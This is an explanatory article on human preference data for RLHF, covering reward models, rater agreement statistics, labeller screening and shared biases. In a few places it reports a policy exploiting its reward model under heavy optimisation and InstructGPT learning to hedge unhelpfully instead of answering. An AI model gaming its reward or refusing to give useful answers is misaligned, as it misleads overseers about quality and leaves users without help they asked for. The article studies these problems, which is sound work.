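# Annotation quality in human preference data: choosing raters, writing guidelines, handling disagreement, and evaluating a model with its own labellers

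## What preference data is and how it trains a model

Preference data is a record of people's choices between answers to the same prompt. A person reads a question or instruction and two or more answers written by a language model, then marks the best answer. Each choice is called a preference comparison. AI companies collect tens of thousands of these comparisons and use them to train the models behind chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

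A language model needs this training because it starts out as a predictor of text, which is a different job from answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before any such training. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. The training uses people's preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can recognise one next to a bad one.

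*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Researchers later used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers typed in. The result was InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

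Labellers judge answers to train the model, and evaluators judge answers to measure the finished model. "Rater" covers both. The same people often do both jobs, or the evaluators come from the same agencies and follow the same instructions. A model that has learned one group's tastes can then look better to that group than it would to anyone else.

### From one choice to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise posts from the forum Reddit. One post they print is enough to illustrate the whole process. In it, a man of twenty asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. One machine summary mentions the beach and the girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. Another leaves out the girl but mentions that this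 is his first date, that it involves cycling, and that he is nervous.

Suppose a labeller is comparing these two summaries. The researchers' criterion was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. The labeller picks the one that mentions the first date, because the request for tips makes little sense without it. Another labeller could reasonably choose the other one. The dataset includes the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary, but not the reason for the choice.

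Some labelling screens offer a tie, some forbid it, and some ask how much better the winner is. According to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale and then reduced the result to a win or loss for training. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so labellers produce many comparisons from one reading of the prompt.

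The next step turns the choices into a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a language model that had already practised on human-written summaries, adding a final layer that outputs the score. To connect scores with choices they used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

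P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to one. Training then consists of adjusting the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

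Suppose the reward model currently gives the first-date summary 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the formula puts the chance that a labeller picks the first-date summary at 69%. If the labeller picks it, the loss is 0.37 and training pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the labeller picks the other summary, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores toward each other more than twice as strongly.

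Now let ten labellers judge the pair, and let seven choose the first-date summary. The average loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.85, because at that gap the formula returns exactly 70%. The reward gap, in other words, ends up recording how lopsided the vote was. This has a consequence for data quality. If the three dissenters clicked carelessly, they have narrowed the gap, but the better summary still wins. Mistakes of this kind, which favour no particular sort of answer, are random error, and more labels average them out. But if all ten labellers lean toward longer summaries because length looks like effort, the reward model acquires a wide gap in favour of length, and another thousand labels from similar people will only confirm it. That is a shared bias. (Most comparisons in the InstructGPT data had a single label, so the averaging there happened across similar prompts and not within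 one.)

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. One reward model that NVIDIA released in 2024 gave the answers on a standard test scores from −33.50 to 2.654. A score of −5 from such a model is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises testing a reward model on comparisons it was not trained on, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

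The last stage trains the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. No person reads these summaries. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so whatever the reward model learned from the labellers, including any errors, affects far more text than they saw.

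A policy under this pressure will also find answers that score well for bad reasons. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the fraction compares the probability of that answer under the new policy with its probability under the starting model. A larger β penalises the policy more for drifting from the starting model, and so from the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. The team tested the danger of drift by training policies with different values of β and asking labellers to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavier optimisation the labellers liked them less and less, until higher reward-model scores went with worse summaries.

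Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's output and repeat the process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model and applies the same pairwise loss to the policy's own probabilities, but it depends on the labels just as much.

### Why labellers choose between answers instead of scoring them

The usual reason for asking raters to compare answers, instead of marking each one out of ten, is that people are bad at giving scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two answers is more accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a lone score always depends on an unstated baseline in the rater's head, whereas in a comparison the baseline is the other answer, which is visible and under the researchers' control.

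Each comparison carries very little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that reward models trained on comparisons can attribute an answer's success to the wrong feature. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer was good, since the preferred one may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the NVIDIA project behind the scores quoted above, released the first public dataset with both scores and preferences for the same answers. Without one, nobody could say which format trains the better reward model. Labellers scored each of two answers on five-point scales, then chose the one they preferred and rated the strength of that preference at one of three levels. They could not declare a tie. When both answers had the same helpfulness score, labellers still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases,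 so the scores had missed differences that people could see.

The advantage nearly disappeared in the trained reward models. On RewardBench, a test that counts how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, the best model trained on helpfulness scores alone reached 93.0. The best model trained on comparisons alone reached 92.7 with a loss that gave more weight to strong preferences, but only 91.5 with the plain loss shown earlier. Training on scores first and comparisons second gave 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using everything the labeller expressed. That seems right, but their labellers stated each preference straight after scoring both answers, so the two sets of labels were hardly independent, and the experiment is better evidence about how to train on labels than about how to collect them.

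### What the developer intends, what labellers reward, what users want

The phrase "human preferences" can refer to at least three different things. The first is the intended standard, which is the notion of quality that the people who commission the labels want the model to learn. The second is what labellers actually choose when they are working for pay, with pages of instructions more or less in mind. The third is what users want for their own purposes, which labellers can usually only guess.

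In an OpenAI summarisation project that preceded the Reddit work, labellers gave high ratings to model summaries that the researchers found fairly poor. The labellers liked summaries that copied passages from the source. Stiennon and colleagues responded by defining a good summary as one the researchers judged good, and coached labellers until their judgements matched. This is defensible for short summaries, but the team doubted that researchers' labels should be the gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

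Clear instructions alone don't ensure that labellers reward what the developer intended. OpenAI told the InstructGPT labellers to reward honest admissions of uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the trained model replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers had come to favour hedging for its own sake, and that the reward model learned this preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists the opposite failure, in which a labeller may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone.

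The intended standard can also shift partway through a project. During training, the InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, so they asked the labellers to put those first.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that their labellers did not write the prompts and had to infer what the users who wrote them wanted. They also distinguish the customers who build products on a model from the people who use those products. A customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course on the subject, still lists as an open question whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users.

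The reward model then adds errors of its own. Stiennon and colleagues compared human evaluators with two reward models on edits that improved a summary while making it shorter. The humans chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time.

### Judgement as training signal and as measurement

Once the policy is trained, raters judge whether its open-ended answers are better than the old policy's, again by choosing between them. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. In the Reddit work, a small model trained on human feedback won 61% of its comparisons against human-written summaries, while a model ten times its size without such training won 43%. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% against GPT-3, the model it started from.

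These figures are counts of votes by particular people under particular instructions, not objective scores. The Reddit models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the larger model's win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%. Whether those five points reflected better summaries depends on how much length the intended standard allows, which more votes cannot settle. For InstructGPT, the same team of about 40 contractors supplied the training labels and did the main evaluation, although Ouyang and colleagues also ran a check with people who had supplied none of the labels.

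### Human preference data in 2026

In 2022 this procedure was nearly all that developers did to a language model after its initial training. Lambert now describes it as one of several parts, used mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to quantify. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning with rewards based on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the shift to January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model made such training central. By 2026 developers including DeepSeek and NVIDIA were training ten or more specialist models and merging their skills into one model.

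Where no program can check the answer, AI systems now make many of the comparisons, and some developers buy no new human labels. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) has a stage called RLHF in which an existing public reward model does all the scoring. This stage takes its prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons but does not use the human choices. How the leading companies divide the work between human and AI preferences is unknown. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

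Much of the human effort has moved from choosing between answers to writing down what a good answer must contain. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of expert judgement, describes these checklists (rubrics) and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checks are impossible. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), describes hundreds of people on one project writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, and puts the industry's total spending on such work in the billions of dollars. Mercor, the firm that hired them, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. This growth shows rising demand for paid human judgement, but the figure covers all kinds of training data and model evaluation and doesn't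 separate out preference comparisons.

Using comparisons to measure models has become a business. Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers, began selling evaluations to companies and reached roughly $100 million in annualized revenue within about eight months.

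## Measuring how far raters agree

Two people who read the same prompt and the same pair of answers often choose differently. In the InstructGPT project, training labellers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. The simplest measure of agreement is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. For a larger group, researchers average the rate over every pair of raters.

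The agreement rate includes matches that happen by chance. Artstein (2017) gives an extreme case in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, a handbook chapter on labelling language data. Annotators search a text of more than 19,000 words for passages about renaming genes, which make up about 1% of the text. Two annotators who marked different words would still agree on 98% of the text, because both left nearly all of it unmarked. The problem is milder in preference comparisons, where raters who choose at random will agree half the time when there are two answers and a quarter of the time when there are four.

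### Cohen's kappa on a small table

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The chance term depends on how often each rater uses each option. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and each picks the answer on the left or the right of the screen:

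| | Ben: left | Ben: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: left** | 44 | 11 | 55 |
| **Ana: right** | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 44 + 29 = 73 of 100 pairs. Ana picks the left answer 55% of the time and Ben 60%. If their choices were independent, both would pick left on 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of pairs and both would pick right on 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%. Chance agreement is therefore 51%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.45.

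On a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, 0.45 counts as "moderate" agreement, though *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. According to Artstein, computational linguists generally want more than 0.8 before they call labels reliable. None of the preference data described below exceeds 0.8.

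Kappa also depends on how the categories are defined. Suppose Ana and Ben compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a new model and one from an old model. Each of them prefers the new model on 89 pairs. They both choose it on 80 pairs, both choose the old model on 2, and disagree on the other 18. Their agreement rate is 82%, but kappa is only 0.08, because two people who each pick the new model 89% of the time would agree on 80% of pairs by chance. If the same choices are recorded as "left" and "right", with the models randomly assigned to sides, chance agreement drops to about 50% and kappa rises to 0.64.

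Both values are correct. The 0.64 measures how far Ana and Ben agree on which answer is better. The 0.08 measures how far they agree on which few pairs the old model won, which is hardly at all. A kappa for preference data means little unless its publisher states which of these it measures.

### Gwet's AC and Krippendorff's alpha

When raters agree often but kappa is low, statisticians call it the kappa paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid this. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but a different term for chance agreement. For two options, the term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of choices that go to the first option. This term is at most one half and shrinks as choices become more lopsided, whereas kappa's grows. For the new and old models, q is 0.89, chance agreement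 is 20%, and AC1 is 0.78.

The choice of coefficient matters with real data too. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of raters has a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same patients. That would move them from "moderate" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. But Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against using that scale for AC1, because it was made for kappa. A high AC1 can also hide disagreement, as it does for Ana and Ben, who score 0.78 but barely agree about where the old model did better.

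Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The chance term comes from pooling all the raters' labels and drawing pairs from the pool at random. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and differ on four. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so two labels drawn from the pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 44%. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

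Alpha suits labelling projects, where few labellers see the whole dataset, because it allows for missing labels and any number of raters. It can also give large disagreements more weight than small ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers label twelve items from 1 to 5, with seven labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.849 if each is weighted by the squared difference between the labels. Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales, gives similar partial credit for near misses. If a team uses an eight-point preference scale, the agreement it reports will therefore depend partly on how much credit the team gives near misses.

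### Whose agreement with whom

A project can measure agreement among labellers, among researchers, and between the two groups. Agreement among labellers shows how much a label depends on who made it. Agreement among researchers shows how settled the intended standard is. If researchers can't apply their own standard consistently, they can't expect labellers to. Agreement between labellers and researchers comes closest to checking whether labellers are applying the standard the team intended.

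Having all three is much better than having one. For example, labellers who agree with each other more than with the researchers have probably settled on a standard of their own.

Artstein requires raters to work separately, so that agreement comes from a shared understanding of the written guidelines and not from talking over each case. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers in the 2020 Reddit summarisation project agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they had discussed them. Discussion settles most disputes, so the 95% doesn't measure how consistently the same people would label on their own.

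Agreement rates are comparable only if the raters judged the same comparisons, or at least equally hard ones. Labeller–researcher agreement in that project ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs (two summaries from the same policy) to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a similar effect among evaluators, three of whom judged each comparison on a seven-point scale. Their agreement, measured by AC2, was near 0.37 when the two models were closely matched, as with Llama 2 and ChatGPT, and near 0.55 when one was clearly better. If agreement falls during a project, the labellers may have become careless, or the answers may have become harder to tell apart.

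Good overall agreement can hide agreement little better than chance on the hard cases. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a question-answering character's replies. Alpha was 0.786 overall. It was 0.794 for direct answers but only 0.097 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell an answer from an evasion, but they did not consistently agree on which evasions were better. A preference dataset that mixes obvious pairs with close ones could have the same weakness, and the close pairs matter most once a model is already good.

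### The published figures on one scale

The early OpenAI figures look odd side by side because the tasks had different numbers of options. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. In one task these were continuations of a story, and the most positive one was to win. In another they were summaries of Reddit posts. The 2020 project asked for a choice between two summaries. To compare them, one can use the kappa formula with chance agreement fixed at 25% for four options and 50% for two. The adjusted values are in brackets:

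| Project | Options | Two labellers | Labeller and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations, 2019 | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| InstructGPT, training labellers | 2 | 72.6% (0.45) | – | – |
| InstructGPT, held-out labellers | 2 | 77.3% (0.55) | – | – |
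| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 2 | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

After the adjustment, agreement among researchers was about the same in 2019 and 2020, at 0.48 and 0.46, although the raw rates were 61% and 73%. Agreement between labellers and researchers on summaries changed much more, rising from 0.17 to 0.54. Differences in the summaries themselves may explain some of that rise, but probably not all of it.

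In the 2020 project, labellers agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference is no evidence that the labellers were better judges. In the InstructGPT project, the held-out labellers agreed with each other more often than the training labellers did, although they had not taken the screening test that the training labellers passed. Better judgement could explain this, but so could easier comparisons or more uniform tastes.

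The low figure in the table comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of an early chat model. The team did not select crowdworkers based on agreement, and later described the workers' average agreement with the researchers as poor. The figure is based on about 320 comparisons, which the team suspected were harder than its data as a whole.

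Agreement also depends on the question labellers answer. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone, 66.5% when judging safety alone, and 61.7% when giving one overall preference. On the adjusted scale, these rates are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Agreement on the overall preference was presumably lower because people weigh helpfulness against safety differently.

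More recent figures are similar. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, or about 0.60 after adjustment. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result is sobering because differences in taste between people cannot explain it.

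The same experiment shows how leaving out close calls raises an agreement rate. Participants preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the "much better" comparisons to test their models. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, and Anthropic dropped ties and the weakest preferences from its dataset. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of 80 clear comparisons and on half of 20 near-ties. Removing the near-ties raises their overall agreement rate from 74% to 80%, although their judgments are the same. Correcting for chance does not undo the effect of this selection.

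Some projects collect scores instead of comparisons, and their coefficients don't belong in the table. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), for example, reports AC2 values between 0.52 and 0.87 for people scoring conversations from 1 to 5. These values include partial credit for near misses, so they can't be compared directly with the much lower adjusted figures above.

### What independent mistakes would predict

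How much of this disagreement would disappear with more labels? A simple model gives an answer. Suppose every comparison has a hidden right answer. Each labeller independently matches it with probability p, and each researcher with probability q. When there are two options, a labeller and a researcher agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Researchers in the 2020 project agreed with each other 73% of the time. Setting q² + (1 − q)² equal to 0.73 gives q = 0.839. On the training comparisons with enough shared labels, a single labeller agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, which gives p = 0.824. Under this model, both groups are a little over 80% accurate, even though both agreement rates are lower.

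Now let three labellers vote. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.918

The majority should then agree with a researcher 0.918 × 0.839 + 0.082 × 0.161 of the time, or about 78%, and Stiennon and colleagues report 77%. The model also predicts that two labellers will agree with each other 71% of the time, and the reported figure is 72%. The fit is good for such a crude model, though the 73% for researchers and the rise from 72% to 77% come from different sets of comparisons.

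A majority of three labellers agreed with a researcher more often than a single labeller did, so at least some of the disagreement was random error that extra labels can remove. If every comparison were either obvious, with everybody agreeing, or a toss-up, with people splitting evenly, the majority would have done no better than a single labeller, because three votes on a toss-up are no better than one.

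The fit still can't rule out a shared bias, because the calculation works the same way whether or not the hidden answer is right. Suppose the researchers share the labellers' taste for longer summaries. The hidden answer is then the one they all tend to prefer, and the agreement rates are unchanged. If that answer departs from the intended standard in one comparison out of ten, a single labeller meets the standard about 76% of the time and a majority of three about 83%. Adding more votes could not raise the majority's rate above 90%.

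A bias that labellers share with each other but not with the researchers is easier to detect. If raters make mistakes independently, labeller–researcher agreement on the adjusted scale equals the square root of (labeller–labeller agreement × researcher–researcher agreement). This also holds for four options if the wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen by mistake. For the 2019 story continuations, the formula predicts that labellers and researchers will agree 47% of the time, close to the reported 44%. For the Reddit summaries, it predicts 52%, but the reported figure is 38%.

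The labellers, then, agreed with each other about something that the researchers didn't accept. This may well have been a liking for copied passages, since Ziegler and colleagues report that some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. However, the table in their appendix gives 38% and 46% as agreement between labellers, while their main text gives the same two numbers as agreement between researchers and labellers. If the main text is right and the table's two rows are swapped, the summaries fit the formula and the story continuations miss it by about 13 points. Either way, one of the two tasks fits badly, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers labelled only a sample of 100 queries.

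### The limit on a reward model's measured accuracy

Inconsistent labellers limit a reward model's measured accuracy, which is the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer a labeller chose. If labellers are right 82% of the time, even a reward model that always favours the right answer will have a measured accuracy of only 82%.

The rate at which labellers agree is the lowest possible ceiling on a reward model's accuracy, though people sometimes treat it as the actual ceiling. The InstructGPT training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their disagreements were all independent slips, spread evenly over the comparisons, each labeller was right about 84% of the time, and a perfect reward model would score 84%. If all the disagreement came from toss-ups, where labellers split evenly, even the best possible model would score only 72.6%. The true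 ceiling should lie somewhere between. InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4% on labellers from the groups that had supplied their training data. If the test comparisons were about as hard as those used to measure agreement, these models were anywhere from almost as good as possible to more than 11 points short. Collecting several labels on each test comparison would help to narrow that range, because it would show where people split evenly and where one person slipped.

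A reward model can also do better than the people it learned from, since training averages over many labellers. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, reports a related result for scores. In that study, 468 crowdworkers scored 900 answers, with about five people scoring each. Alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average. The HumanAgencyBench team reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with o3.

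A low agreement rate therefore doesn't make a dataset useless for training. But a bias the labellers share can raise a reward model's measured accuracy. A model that learns their preference for long answers will score higher because the test labels contain the same preference.

### Reliability and validity

Statisticians separate reliability, which is whether repeated measurements give the same result, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. Geijer and colleagues note that checking validity requires an outside criterion, and that Krippendorff's alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random differences.

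Raters can agree on the wrong answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, had instructions to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful, yet they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Two crowdworkers who both choose such an answer raise the agreement rate, while a third who clicks the link and chooses the other answer lowers it.

According to Artstein and Poesio in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, agreement can show that raters have absorbed a similar understanding of their guidelines. Artstein calls reliability a necessary but not sufficient condition for correct labels. High agreement doesn't guarantee that preference labels are correct either. But reliability is less strictly necessary for preference data, since a reward model can learn a good deal from labels that are individually unreliable, and Artstein himself allows that statistical models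 can sometimes recover correct labels from inconsistent annotators.

A rater may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the usual training method assumes that people hold a preference between the answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the truth. The paper accepts that these assumptions hold well for some comparisons but says the field has no tools yet for telling which. Having raters repeat comparisons after a few days is a partial test. A reversed choice is poor evidence of a settled preference, but even a consistent choice may only reflect a stable habit, such as picking the longer answer.

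Raters can agree and still be wrong, which is especially easy to see with AI judges. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pairs, well above the rate for people. Language models learn from much the same text, and often from each other's output, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

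## Choosing labellers and keeping their work honest

Agreement rates depend heavily on who the raters are. A team that wants preference data can post the work on a crowdsourcing site, hire and train a few dozen contractors, or pay specialists in the subject. It then has to decide how to test applicants and whom to keep once labels start coming in.

### Crowdworkers, trained contractors and experts

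Anthropic used crowdworkers for its 2022 assistant. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers publish about their labelling, the company began with US workers who had "master" status on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, selected the most prolific, and later hired more through the freelance site Upwork. It largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for more diverse data. OpenAI wanted a smaller group it could train. For InstructGPT, it gave about 40 contractors detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

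Experts usually cost more than crowdworkers, so a developer needs to know whether their labels are better. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, allows a direct comparison. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs of answers has four labels, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts and crowdworkers on a task close to preference labelling, judging how well one person had responded to another's troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert called the response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way on any of those conversations. The paper suggests that the crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid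 too little attention to context.

The 48% figure probably makes the crowdworkers look worse than they were. A conversation counts if even one crowdworker gives it an odd reading, so the figure rises with the number of crowdworkers per conversation. The comparison also covers only conversations that the median expert called dismissive, which favours the experts. Still, "dismissive" and "understanding" are close to opposites, and a company training a model to comfort people would want labellers who can tell them apart.

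Crowdworkers also did worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a wider comparison covering text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Their agreement with other human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models. The 95% interval for the gap excludes zero but is wide, from 0.033 to 0.226. The crowdworkers responded to ambiguous texts in the same way as everyone else, so they weren't clicking at random.

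Experts disagree too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, experts scored the same 60 cases on three factors. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this kind of disagreement as something to study rather than noise to remove. Even when a question has a right answer, experts sometimes get it wrong. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, cite research that puts practising radiologists' error rate at about 3–5%, and ask whether medical training data needs independent labels from several radiologists.

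Expertise should help most with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice, such as a wrong drug dose or a tactless reply to someone in distress. Whether an answer is too chatty is a matter of taste, so an expert's preference should count no more than anyone else's.

### The InstructGPT screening test

The fullest public account of a screening test for preference labellers is still an appendix by Ouyang and colleagues. Some of the customers' prompts were sensitive, so they wanted labellers who would notice harmful content. Candidates had to do four things:

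1. Flag sensitive text. The researchers had marked a set of prompts and answers as sensitive or not, where "sensitive" meant anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political content. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Rank answers. Candidates ranked several model answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
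3. Write answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
4. Say for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement on the flagging and on the comparisons, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers used their judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results, because the last question had no right answer.

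A 75% cut-off is quite demanding. The researchers in OpenAI's earlier summarisation project agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons, so a typical researcher there would have narrowly failed a test of similar difficulty. Luck also matters on a short test. If the test has 50 comparisons, a candidate needs 38 matches to pass. Someone whose long-run agreement is 70% will pass about 22% of the time, and someone at 80% will fail about 19% of the time. Soft limits make sense because roughly one in five of these borderline candidates will get the wrong result.

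Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nearly 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Chalkidis says 53% were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure comes from a question about ethnicity. These figures describe the team only roughly, because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points and more than half the team did not reply.

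Meta also tested applicants for labelling work on Llama 2. According to Chalkidis, the tests included questions on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics, along with exercises in grading and writing answers. He points out that Meta may have tested only the people who wrote example answers, not those who compared answers.

### What screening for agreement removes

Two of OpenAI's four criteria for choosing labellers measured agreement with the researchers. This screens out careless people, but also careful people who disagree with them.

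Suppose 80 of 100 candidates share the researchers' view that a chatbot should give an opinion when asked about politics, and 20 think it should stay neutral. The right answer in 30% of the test comparisons depends on this question. Candidates pick the answer that fits their own view 85% of the time on those comparisons, and the researchers' answer 85% of the time on the rest. The 80 who agree with the researchers score about 85%. The other 20 score 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 15% = 64%, so a cut-off of 75% removes them.

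The remaining labellers now look more consistent, although none of them has become more careful. Two people drawn at random from the original group would have agreed on about 70% of comparisons, and two from the screened group agree on about 74%. The reward model will learn that chatbots should give political opinions, and its training data will not reflect the view of the fifth of the candidates who thought otherwise.

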